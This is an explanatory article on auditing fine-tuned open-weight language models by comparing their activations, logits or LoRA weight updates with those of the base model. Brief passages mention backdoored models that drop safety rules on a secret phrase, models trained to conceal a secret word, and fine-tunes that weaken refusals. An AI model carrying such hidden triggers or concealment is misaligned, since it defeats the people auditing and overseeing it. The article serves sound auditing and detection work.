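# Identifying what a fine-tuned open-weight language model specialises in by comparing it with its base model

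## Base models, fine-tuned models and domains

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers who want a specialised model usually take an existing one, the base model, and train it further on a smaller dataset to produce a fine-tuned model. The subject or task area of that dataset (medicine, law, mathematics, code) is the fine-tuned model's domain. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. Public hubs such as Hugging Face hold many models fine-tuned from a few base models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Several research groups have tried to identify a fine-tuned model's domain from how it differs from its base. The wider study of differences between two versions of a model is called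 model diffing.

It is often unclear what a fine-tuned model on a public hub was trained to do. For example, an auditor might need to work out the purpose of a model listed as "llama-8b-run3-merged" (an invented name), with no description or training data. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) write in *Delta Activations* that hub models often have ambiguous names and thin documentation, and rarely link to their training data. Even developers who keep good records may not share them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that fine-tuning datasets are often private or too large to work with directly.

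A fine-tuned model's answers are limited evidence of what it specialises in. A general base model can already produce a fair amount about drug doses and contract law, so a competent answer about drug doses doesn't prove that a model was fine-tuned on medicine. Comparing the model with its base model removes what the two share and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

The comparison depends on choosing the right base model. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) examines three medical models. Two of them, both from the Aloe family, were fine-tuned from plain pretrained models. The third, MediPhi, was fine-tuned from Phi-3.5-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, because the Phi series has no public version without that training. Phi-3.5-Instruct is therefore the base model for MediPhi. If an auditor compared a medical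 model built on an instruction-tuned model with an earlier version that lacked instruction training, they would mistake the effects of that training for part of the specialism.

### Tokens, layers, activations and logits

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position using that vector and those at earlier positions. The vector a layer produces at a given position is called an activation, or often a "hidden state". The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Because information flows only from earlier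 positions to later ones, only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, which makes it a natural place to look for an effect that depends on all of it.

After the final layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is e^ℓ(v) divided by the sum of e^ℓ(u) over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

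Comparing logits can reveal changes that are hard to see in the generated text. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" by 1 in a context that has nothing to do with baking, and leaves every other logit alone. The odds of "cake" go up by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes roughly 2.7 in 10,000. Someone reading the model's answers would almost never notice this change, but would see it immediately by comparing the two models' logits. The method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) relies on shifts of this kind.

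### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight. The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and it contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. The developer freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product stands in for the change. If x is the input to the matrix and h the output, then

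h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that the developer chooses.

A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so each has 32,768 numbers and the pair has 65,536, or 0.4% of the original. The product BA is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can change every entry of W₀, but those changes can lie along at most eight independent directions. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices and using a rank of 4.

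A developer may upload B and A alone, as a LoRA adapter, or add their scaled product to W₀ and upload the merged model. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the scaled product, up to rounding error.

### Clustering, classification and description

"What was this model trained for?" can mean different things, and the methods differ accordingly.

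An auditor with many unlabelled models may only want to group similar ones together, which is called clustering. Xu and colleagues represent each model as a vector, called its Delta Activations, which records how far the model's activations shift from the base model's on a few generic prompts. They then look at which vectors lie close together. Clustering needs no labelled examples, but it doesn't identify what the models in each group specialise in. If a model is grouped with five others, auditors learn something about its domain only if they know the purpose of at least one of the five.

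Classification assigns a model to one of several domains that the auditor chose beforehand. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 LoRA fine-tunes of one small base model in five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose) and trained classifiers to tell the domains apart. This method requires first collecting or making fine-tuned models whose domains are known. The classifier can return only the labels in that collection, so Rane's classifiers would assign a model tuned on tax law to one of the five domains.

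Without a list of candidate domains, an investigator has to describe the model's specialism in free text. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, convert activation differences into readable tokens, while Kocher and colleagues collect the tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most consistently. In both papers, the investigator is another language model, which uses these tokens to write a description. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens include "Culinary", and the investigator writes a sentence about technical cookery. Free-form descriptions are harder to grade than labels. Both groups had a further language model grade each description from 1 to 5 against the true training objective, so their scores depend partly on the grader.

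### What a domain is not

A domain can include several datasets. Rane's medical domain covers four, including PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) and MedQA-USMLE (questions from medical licensing exams). Rane got close to perfect results when identifying another model trained on a dataset already represented in the classifier's training data, such as PubMedQA. Recognising a model as medical was much harder when its dataset was new to the classifier, and the results were far from perfect. Xu and colleagues' main experiment uses one dataset per domain, split into three non-overlapping parts, so all its medical models are trained on PubMedQA. A tight medical cluster could therefore reflect either the domain or the dataset.

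The format of the training data, as well as its subject, affects how a fine-tuned model differs from its base. Kocher and colleagues studied a model trained on documents about cakes and about comments in computer code, and sorted the boosted tokens into groups. One group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which they traced to the headings of the training documents. An auditor could mistake such a group for evidence of another subject. Xu and colleagues found that models also cluster, though less tightly, when their datasets differ mainly in style and structure, such as open dialogue and step-by-step reasoning. When Rane's classifier worked from generated text, it most often confused code with mathematics, which Rane connects with the symbolic, step-by-step answers in both kinds of data.

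A model's domain describes its training data, not its skill, and the data may be bad. Some of the models that Minder and colleagues examined were fine-tuned on deliberately harmful medical advice. Their domain is medicine, but nobody should rely on them for medical advice. Another model was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, which a different research group had generated to pass on a fondness for cats. The traces in its activations pointed to cats, so the effect of the data was unrelated to its subject.

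Fine-tuning on a domain usually changes other things as well. Tanwar and colleagues found that removing the weight changes that made their models medical also made the models poor at following instructions. Safety behaviour can shift even when the data look harmless. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face to study such side effects, including a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base therefore reflects format, skill and side effects as well as the domain, and a correct domain label leaves most safety questions unanswered.

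### Weights, activations and outputs

How an auditor can go about any of this depends on which parts of the model are open to inspection. Rane distinguishes three levels.

| Level of access | What the auditor examines | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights ("white-box") | The LoRA matrices, or the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights | The model files, and the base model's files if the adapter is merged; no need to run either model |
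| Activations ("grey-box") | Vectors from inside the model on chosen prompts | Hardware to run the model and software that records its internal states |
| Outputs ("black-box") | Generated text, sometimes with next-token probabilities | A way to send prompts and receive answers |

Anyone with the hardware can get all three kinds of evidence from an open-weight model on a hub, and the choice among them depends on cost and on which proves most informative. For a model behind a company's paid interface, the auditor usually has only outputs. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which needs activations.

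Black-box methods differ in how much of a model's output they need. Rane's main black-box test used the generated text plus the probabilities at each step, and a stricter version used the text alone. Kocher and colleagues' method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, from both models, on the same text. Many commercial interfaces return far less than this. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, or the logits will not line up.

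### The silhouette score

Research on clustering needs a number for how well the groups separate, and Xu and colleagues use the silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. For a single model,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the mean distance from the model to the others in its own group, and b is the mean distance from the model to the members of the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to +1.

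Suppose a medical model lies at a mean distance of 0.2 from the other medical models and 0.8 from the legal ones, the nearest other group. Then s = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, and the model is much closer to the medical group. If the distances were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, s would be (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.6, or about −0.17, and the model would be slightly closer to the legal group. Because the formula divides by the larger distance, doubling every distance leaves s unchanged, so s can be used to compare vectors of very different sizes.

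Papers normally report the average over all models. A common rule of thumb is that an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak, though high values are harder to reach when the vectors have many dimensions. The average can hide differences between models. The two models above average 0.29, which represents neither of them well. The experimenters in this research group the models by their known domains, so the score measures how well those domains separate, not the share of unlabelled models that a method would classify correctly.

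### A trace on an empty prompt

Xu and colleagues start with a small demonstration that a model tuned on a domain such as medicine sometimes differs from its base in a telling way even when the prompt has nothing to do with that domain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on mathematics, code and medicine, then gave the models a standard instruction template with no real content. The instruction was "Please provide a response" and the input was the single word "Input".

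Most of the replies were generic and repetitive, but a few were not. The mathematics model's reply included "the number 40 is the output". The code model's reply introduced a solution and began a Python function that tests for prime numbers. The medical model generated a sentence about patients who had suffered no ill effects from "these medications", although no medication had been mentioned.

The LoRA equation adds the term BAx to the output for every input x, including prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning domain. Training might leave that term small on unrelated inputs, but if every training example is medical, the training objective doesn't specifically reward this.

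The demonstration is weak evidence because the three replies are selected examples, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often such replies occurred. The prompt may also have been less neutral than it looks, because it is worded almost the same as the general-purpose template they list for fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of medical questions preceded by "Below is an instruction that describes a task" could well produce medical text when given that phrase again.

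That objection does not apply to Minder and colleagues, who ran their models on ordinary web text with no instruction template and still found the training subject in the average activation differences over the first five tokens. But their models were mostly extreme cases, each trained on data with a single narrow theme. Text generated by less extreme models may not reveal the training subject. Xu and colleagues measured activations instead of relying on the generated text because few replies were revealing.

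## Computing a vector from activations or outputs

Delta Activations represents each fine-tuned model as one vector, which an auditor can store and compare with other models' vectors. Xu and colleagues compute the vector in five steps.

1. Choose a small, fixed set of probe prompts. Theirs has five, all generic instructions with no subject matter.
2. Run the base model on each prompt and record the last token's activation at the final layer.
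3. Run the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and record the same activation.
4. For each prompt, subtract the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's.
5. Average these differences over the prompts.

If h^f(x) is the last token's final-layer activation when model f reads prompt x, and there are N prompts, then

Δ_f(x) = h^f(x) − h^base(x)

v_f = (1/N) · [Δ_f(x₁) + … + Δ_f(x_N)]

In a toy case with two prompts and activations of only three numbers, the base model's activations are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the fine-tuned model's are (1, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 2). The differences are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1), and their average is (0, 2, 0.5). Fine-tuning did not change the first number. It raised the second by 2 on both prompts, so averaging keeps that change at full size. It raised the third by 1 on only one prompt, so averaging halves that change.

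The procedure takes little compute because neither model has to generate any text. Each model processes each prompt once, and for Llama-3.1-8B the result is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector depends only on the model and its base, so adding new models to a collection leaves the existing vectors unchanged. With methods that fit a whole collection jointly, such as principal component analysis, adding a model can change the existing vectors.

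When two fine-tuned models share a base, subtracting the base model's average activation changes the angle between their vectors but not the distance. For models f and g, the base terms cancel in v_f − v_g, so the straight-line distance is the same with or without the subtraction. In the toy case, the fine-tuned model's average activation is (0.5, 2.5, 2). Suppose a second model averages (0.5, 0.5, 4.5), which makes its Delta Activations vector (0, 0, 3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 0.71 for the raw averages and 0.24 after subtraction, because the raw vectors share a component that comes from the base model. The subtraction therefore matters for any comparison by cosine, and for comparing models that have different bases.

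### The models used to test the design

Xu and colleagues tested the details of the procedure on three pools of models, one for each of the base models Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A pool consists of 15 LoRA fine-tunes, three for each of five domains. One dataset stands for each domain:

- law: LegalBench, from which they used questions about privacy policies
- mathematics: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems
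- medicine: PubMedQA
- commonsense reasoning: HellaSwag, where the task is to pick what happens next in a short scene
- code: programming instructions from the OpenCoder project

Each dataset was cut into three disjoint splits of 3,000 examples, and one model was trained on each split for three epochs. All 15 models in a pool have the same LoRA rank (8), learning rate and batch size, so they differ mainly in their training data.

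They report the silhouette score for each variant of the procedure, averaged over the three pools. The standard version (five generic instructions, last token, final layer) scores .61. Each of the other variants changes one choice from the standard version.

| Choice | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts | one .57; five .61; twenty .61 |
| Length of prompts | one word .45; one sentence .59; full instruction template .61 |
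| Content of prompts | domain-specific .42; Wikipedia text .44; generic instruction .61 |
| Token position | first .22; middle .39; last .61; weighted average of all .64 |
| Layer | one third of depth .51; half .61; two thirds .64; last .61 |

These figures have no error ranges, and each is based on 45 models, so a gap of .03 could easily be noise. The gaps for prompt content and token position are much larger. Each domain here is represented by a single dataset, so the best choices for recognising medicine across many medical datasets might be different.

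### Choosing the probe prompts

Five prompts do slightly better than one, and twenty do no better than five. All the prompts are paraphrases of one template, most of them written by GPT-4o, and four of the twenty repeat earlier ones word for word, so a more varied set of twenty might do better. Rane used 200 prompts, including "Describe your morning routine," to collect both activations and generated text.

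Very short prompts do worse, though the one-word versions ("Response:", "Answer:", "Explanation:", "Solution:" and "Discussion:") still reach .45. In such short prompts, the choice of word may matter a good deal ("Solution:" could suggest mathematics), and there is less context before the last token.

The content of the prompts makes a bigger difference. Replacing the generic instructions with random Wikipedia text lowers the score from .61 to .44. This may be because the instructions call for a response without specifying its subject, so the model can respond with whatever subject it learned in fine-tuning. But the instructions also resemble the fine-tuning templates, an advantage specific to this experiment. The first probe prompt is the general-purpose template itself, and the task-specific templates that Xu and colleagues list have similar openings, such as "Below is a medical question"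 and "Below is a grade-school math problem".

Some of the gap between .61 and .44 could therefore come from the probe matching the training format. An auditor who downloads a model from a hub usually won't know its training template, and might get a result closer to the Wikipedia figure. That figure is still well above zero, so the match can't fully explain the clusters.

### Why domain-specific prompts do worse

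Prompts about particular domains score lowest for content, at .42. This is surprising, since asking about medicine seems the obvious way to find out whether a model specialises in it. Xu and colleagues suggest that such prompts suppress the specialisation and make the models harder to tell apart. A question about drug doses steers any competent model towards that subject, including the base model and the model tuned on law, whereas a generic instruction doesn't steer them towards any particular domain.

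In the available measurements, fine-tuning shifts a model's activations more on prompts from the fine-tuning domain than on neutral ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) examined 80 models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word in a guessing game, 20 from each of four originals. They rescaled all activations to the same length, then compared each model's activations with the original's on the same prompts. They measured the shift in units of the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median shift was 0.30 on prompts about the game and 0.09 on neutral ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.72 and 0.18. Across the four originals, prompts about the game shifted the activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral ones.

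The ratio may not carry over exactly, because hiding a word is not a domain like medicine. Still, a small shift is unlikely to explain the poor clustering. A large shift would not by itself raise the silhouette score, which ignores overall scale and depends on how far apart the domains lie relative to the spread within each one.

A better explanation may be that a domain-specific prompt affects the models unevenly. Xu and colleagues point to work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland on how training on one example changes a model's response to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula. For a single training step on a prompt x with answer y, the change in the log-probabilities of the next token after some other prompt x′ is approximately

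Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits, which are the model's scores for the possible next tokens, so it determines the direction in which the example pushes those scores. K measures how much a weight change that alters the logits after x also alters them after x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. If K were zero, training on x would not change the model's response to x′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that K stays relatively stable during training, while G gradually changes.

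If x′ is a generic instruction, K should be similar for all five domains, because their training examples are all instructions and resemble x′ about equally. The differences between the models then come mostly from G, which depends on the answers they were trained to give. If x′ is a medical question, K should be large for medical training examples and smaller for the rest. The medical models would move a long way, while the models for law, mathematics and code would move less and might end up close together, which would lower the average score. This is an inference from the formula, as Xu and colleagues did not measure K for their prompts.

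If the inference is right, specialised prompts should do as well as generic ones when all the models come from one domain. Xu and colleagues used both kinds of prompt to cluster models by sub-specialty within medicine and within coding. They had eight medical models trained on four kinds of medical data, and six coding models trained on C++, Python or Java. For code, the two kinds of prompt did about equally well (.668 for generic, .674 for specialised). For medicine, the specialised prompts were still clearly worse (.533 against .657). So uneven shifts explain at most part of the effect. On their project page, Xu and colleagues leave open how best to design probe prompts and why, in theory, generic ones work. They also don't print the domain-specific prompts they used, which makes the .42 hard to investigate.

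### Choosing the token and the layer

The first token's activation cannot depend on the rest of the prompt, so it reflects only how fine-tuning changed the processing of that token. Even so, it partly separates the domains, with a score of .22. The score rises to .39 in the middle of the prompt and .61 at the end, where the activation can depend on every word. An average over all tokens, weighted towards the later ones, scores .64.

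Earlier tokens work better for some purposes. Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens, a method for describing an unknown domain, uses early tokens and a middle layer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who converted activation differences into sentences, recovered the secret words most reliably from the fixed tokens that come before the user's prompt. Both groups want to describe a difference in words, whereas Xu and colleagues need vectors that are close together for similar models.

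A layer at two thirds of the model's depth scores .64, which is better than the final layer, and one at half depth does as well as the final layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared the layers of three models on a standard benchmark for representing text as vectors. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A plausible reason is that the last layers are devoted to choosing the next token, so they lose some information about the text as a whole.

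Xu and colleagues kept the last token and the last layer as their default for simplicity, although this lowered performance by about .03. They changed one setting at a time, so it's unclear whether using a weighted average of tokens at a layer two thirds of the way through the model would improve performance more than either change alone.

### Vectors from generated text and from logits

The same idea can be applied to outputs instead of activations. The most direct way is to collect the text that a fine-tuned model generates in response to the probe prompts and pass it to a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Xu and colleagues used an encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces vectors of 384 numbers. These vectors clustered the models by domain much less well than Delta Activations did.

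Vectors that cluster poorly can still contain information about the domain. Rane used the same encoder, averaged the vectors of each model's answers to the 200 neutral prompts, and trained a classifier on the averages. The classifier identified the right domain out of five for 61% of models whose dataset it had never seen, compared with 20% for guessing. The two studies also differ in their base models and prompts. Rane's explanation is that the text vectors do contain the domain, but other things vary more. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which of the 384 numbers are relevant, while clustering is affected by all the variation. The silhouette scores in the table above measure how much the domain dominates a vector, so a classifier might still work well on a variant with a low score.

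Delta Logits replace the activation with the logits for the next token. The auditor subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the prompts as before. Xu and colleagues get a silhouette score of .51. The LoRA adapters in these pools change the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the output matrix, which converts the final activation into logits. Apart from normalisation and similar fixed steps, the difference in logits is the output matrix multiplied by the difference in final-layer activations. Delta Logits therefore contain little information that Delta Activations lack, but they give more weight to directions that affect many token scores, which seems to make the clusters somewhat less distinct. They are also much longer, with 125,856 numbers instead of 4,096. However, an auditor can compute them without access to the model's internals if the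 full set of logits is available.

### Delta Meaning

Activations and logits can only be compared between models that produce vectors of the same length. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B have activations of different lengths, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with Delta Meaning, which records the probability each model assigns to a fixed set of texts.

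They adapted the idea from Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, who represent the meaning of a prompt by how likely a model finds various continuations of it. The score for a continuation is its inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

m = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k)^(1/k)

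where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the k-th root stops long continuations from scoring low merely because they are long.

To compute Delta Meaning, the auditor samples 20 continuations of each probe prompt from the base model. Both models then score every continuation, and the auditor subtracts the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the prompts, which leaves a vector of 20 numbers. Suppose one continuation has two tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, so the score is 0.25. If the fine-tuned model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, its score is 0.5 and the difference is +0.25. (The formula in Xu and colleagues' appendix has an extra minus sign, which would give perplexity itself, 4 and 2 in this example. The text calls the quantity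 inverse perplexity, and that is how Liu and colleagues define it.)

Each number in the vector corresponds to a text rather than a position inside the network, so models of different sizes can be compared. Xu and colleagues tested this on ten models, two per domain, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Four of the five domains formed clusters, with a silhouette score of .32. The models must all score the same continuations, or the numbers in their vectors will not correspond.

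On the three main pools, Delta Meaning scores .20, much worse than the alternatives. One possible reason is that its vector is short, and Xu and colleagues say that more continuations would make it more informative. The choice of continuations may also hurt. They come only from the base model's responses to generic prompts, so few are likely to be about medicine or law, and the fine-tuned model has little chance to show a preference for such text. Liu and colleagues, who compare two prompts within one model, avoid this by sampling continuations of both. Averaging across prompts may also hurt, because it combines the scores of unrelated continuations, such as the third continuation of each prompt, into one entry. Keeping all 100 scores from five prompts as separate entries would avoid this.

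Other researchers use human-written text instead of sampled continuations. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each of 1,018 models by the log-probabilities it gives to 10,000 short passages from a public training corpus. After centring, the squared distance between two such vectors is approximately proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. These distances therefore have a clear meaning, unlike those between Delta Activations.

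These vectors describe whole models, however, and often reflect a model's family more than its specialism. The ten nearest neighbours of Llama-3-8B in that collection include Medical-Llama3-8B, a medical fine-tune, along with several general-purpose chat models built on Llama-3-8B. Models specialised in code are an exception and form a fairly compact region of their own. An auditor interested in domains could subtract the base model's vector here too, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) instead scores each response given a prompt and subtracts the score the response would get without the prompt.

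Scores averaged per token are not quite comparable across model families, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* deals with this by dividing its divergences by the text's length in bytes. Delta Meaning, as Xu and colleagues define it, is averaged per token.

### Do the vectors add up?

Many fine-tuned models on public hubs have learned from a mixture of datasets. Xu and colleagues claim that Delta Activations handle mixtures in a simple way: the vector of a model trained on two datasets together is approximately the sum of the vectors of two models trained on them separately,

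v(D₁ ∪ D₂) ≈ v(D₁) + v(D₂)

If this held closely, an auditor could try to split an unknown model's vector into, say, a medical part and a legal part, and so identify both domains.

The test measured cosine similarities between vectors for models trained on pairs of domains and vectors for models trained on single domains. The vector for the model trained on both mathematics and commonsense reasoning has a cosine similarity of .58 with the mathematics vector, .48 with the commonsense vector and .65 with the sum of the two. For each of the other nine pairs, the similarity with the sum is also higher than with either single-domain vector.

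That is a much weaker result than equality. A vector that is similar to both parts will often be more similar to their sum, even if the effects of the two datasets don't add, because summing the parts reinforces what they share and partly averages out the rest. Suppose fine-tuning on any dataset shifts the activations in a common direction g, perhaps because all the models learn to answer briefly, and each model also has its own shift, equal in size to g and perpendicular to g and to the other models' own shifts. The vectors for the two separate models are g + e₁ and g + e₂, and the vector for the mixed model is g + e₃. The mixed vector's cosine with each part is .50, but its cosine with their sum, 2g + e₁ + e₂, is 2/√12, or about .58, although it contains nothing specific to either dataset.

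The real models do not fit this simplified case exactly, since some mixed models are much closer to one part than to the other. But the test cannot distinguish true additivity from a shared component. Comparing each mixed model with the sum of two domains it was not trained on would help. If that cosine were nearly as high as the one for its own two domains, the shared component would account for most of the similarity.

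The sum would equal the mixed vector only if their cosine were 1 and their lengths were the same. A cosine of .65 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. Even with the best rescaling, the sum accounts for .65², or 42%, of the mixed vector's squared length. Of the ten pairs, mathematics and medicine has the highest cosine, .81, which accounts for 66%, and code and law has the lowest, .59. It is unrealistic to expect a cosine of 1, because even two models trained on different samples of the same mixture would not have identical vectors. Xu and colleagues do not report how similar two such models are, so it's hard to say how far .65 falls short of what is achievable.

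The gain from adding the second part also varies a lot. For code and medicine, the cosine rises from .58 with the closer part to .69 with the sum. For four of the ten pairs, it rises by only about .02. One of these pairs is mathematics and code, where the mixed model has a cosine of .70 with the mathematics model, .27 with the code model and .73 with the sum. An auditor who compared this mixed model with single-domain examples would probably label it a mathematics model and could easily miss that it had also been trained on code.

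## Reading the domain from the weights

Delta Activations, Delta Logits and Delta Meaning depend on the choice of prompts, and a poor choice can make similar models look unrelated. An auditor who works from the weights alone needs no prompts, and some methods don't require running the model at all. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that running every adapter in a large collection takes a lot of compute, and that the weight file may be the only reliable evidence about a poorly documented adapter.

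*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives another reason to examine the weights: activations only show how a model responds to the inputs someone tried. Suppose a developer trained a model to drop its safety rules whenever a secret phrase appears. If no probe prompt contains the phrase, the activations may look normal, but the weights will still have changed.

Comparing the full weights of two models reveals little about their domains, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Tanwar and colleagues found consistently high cosine similarity between their medical models' weights and those of the base models. A medical model and a legal model built on the same base would presumably also look almost identical. The auditor therefore needs the weight difference, ΔW. A LoRA adapter file contains only this difference, so no subtraction is needed. However, the file stores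 it as two matrices, B and A, and comparing those directly can be very misleading.

### One update, many pairs of factors

Suppose a rank-1 adapter for a matrix with two rows and two columns has the column B = (2, 0) and the row A = (1, 3). Each row of the product BA is one entry of B multiplied by A, so BA has the rows (2, 6) and (0, 0). If B is instead (−2, 0) and A is (−1, −3), the minus signs cancel and BA is unchanged.

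These two adapters would change the model in exactly the same way. But if an auditor flattened each one into a list of numbers, the lists would be (2, 0, 1, 3) and (−2, 0, −1, −3), which have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value.

The problem goes beyond signs. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so BG and G⁻¹A give the same update as B and A. In the rank-1 example, G is the single number −1. If G were 10, the factors would be (20, 0) and (0.1, 0.3), and the flattened list would have a cosine of 0.55 with the original. At rank 8, G has 64 entries that can vary almost freely, and each adapted matrix in the model can have a different G.

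Training can have a similar effect to applying a random G to a finished adapter. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so runs with different random seeds can reach similar updates through different factors. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) compares the factors learned in different fine-tuning runs of the language model RoBERTa. Starting with zeros in A and random numbers in B instead reversed the pattern of differences between the learned matrices. The similarity of raw factors therefore depends partly on how training started. This may be one reason why, as Rane notes, flattened adapter weights clustered poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

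Multiplying B by A and comparing the products avoids this problem, but a product can be hundreds of times larger than its factors, and a large model may have hundreds of adapted matrices. An auditor who only wants a cosine can use a shortcut. The dot product of two flattened updates, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each bracket is only r by r, so the auditor never has to compute the large products. This only measures the similarity between two adapters. To describe a single adapter in a way that doesn't depend on its factors, researchers use the singular value decomposition.

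### The QR and singular value construction

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes an update as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ, which is never negative. The directions all have length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. When an activation x enters the matrix, the update adds

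ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + … + σ_r(v_r·x)u_r

v₁ determines which inputs trigger the first component, u₁ what it adds to the output, and σ₁ how strongly. The decomposition depends only on ΔW, so every pair of factors for the same update gives the same result, except that u₁ and v₁ may both flip sign.

Decomposing the full matrix is slow, so Han et al. and Rane both avoid it by using the QR decomposition. This splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R.

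1. Split B into Q_B R_B, and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only r by r.
3. Compute the SVD of M. Its singular values are also the singular values of ΔW.
4. Multiply the output directions of M by Q_B, and its input directions by Q_A, to get the directions of ΔW.

This is exact, because ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ and multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles. Han and colleagues measured a median of 0.8 milliseconds per update, compared with 73 for the direct method. When adapters have different scaling constants, an auditor should also multiply M by α/r, as Rane does, because the same B and A have more effect when α is larger.

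In the toy example, B = (2, 0) has length 2, so Q_B is (1, 0) and R_B is 2. A = (1, 3) has length √10, or about 3.16, so Q_A is about (0.32, 0.95) and R_A is 3.16. M is then the single number 6.32, which is the singular value. The output direction is (1, 0) and the input direction is (0.32, 0.95).

The directions may instead come out as (−1, 0) and (−0.32, −0.95), with the same singular value of 6.32, because flipping the signs of both leaves their product unchanged. A fixed rule, such as making the entry with the largest magnitude in each output direction positive, removes this ambiguity. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the update can also rotate their directions a long way.

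The construction removes differences in how an update is written, but not differences between the updates themselves, some of which come from random initialisation. Every row of BA is a combination of the rows of A. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if training moves A only a little from its random starting point, two adapters trained on the same data with different seeds will have mostly unrelated input directions. An untrained measure such as cosine similarity could then miss that the adapters share a domain.

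### What singular values leave out

Singular values are convenient features because there are only r of them per matrix and they have no sign ambiguity, but they leave out much of what an auditor wants to know. They measure how large an update is and how evenly it spreads over different directions, whereas the subject of the training data should show up mainly in the directions themselves. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning on LoRAs* that negating one factor reverses the whole update and could ruin the model, but leaves every singular value unchanged. An update in a completely different direction could also have the same singular values.

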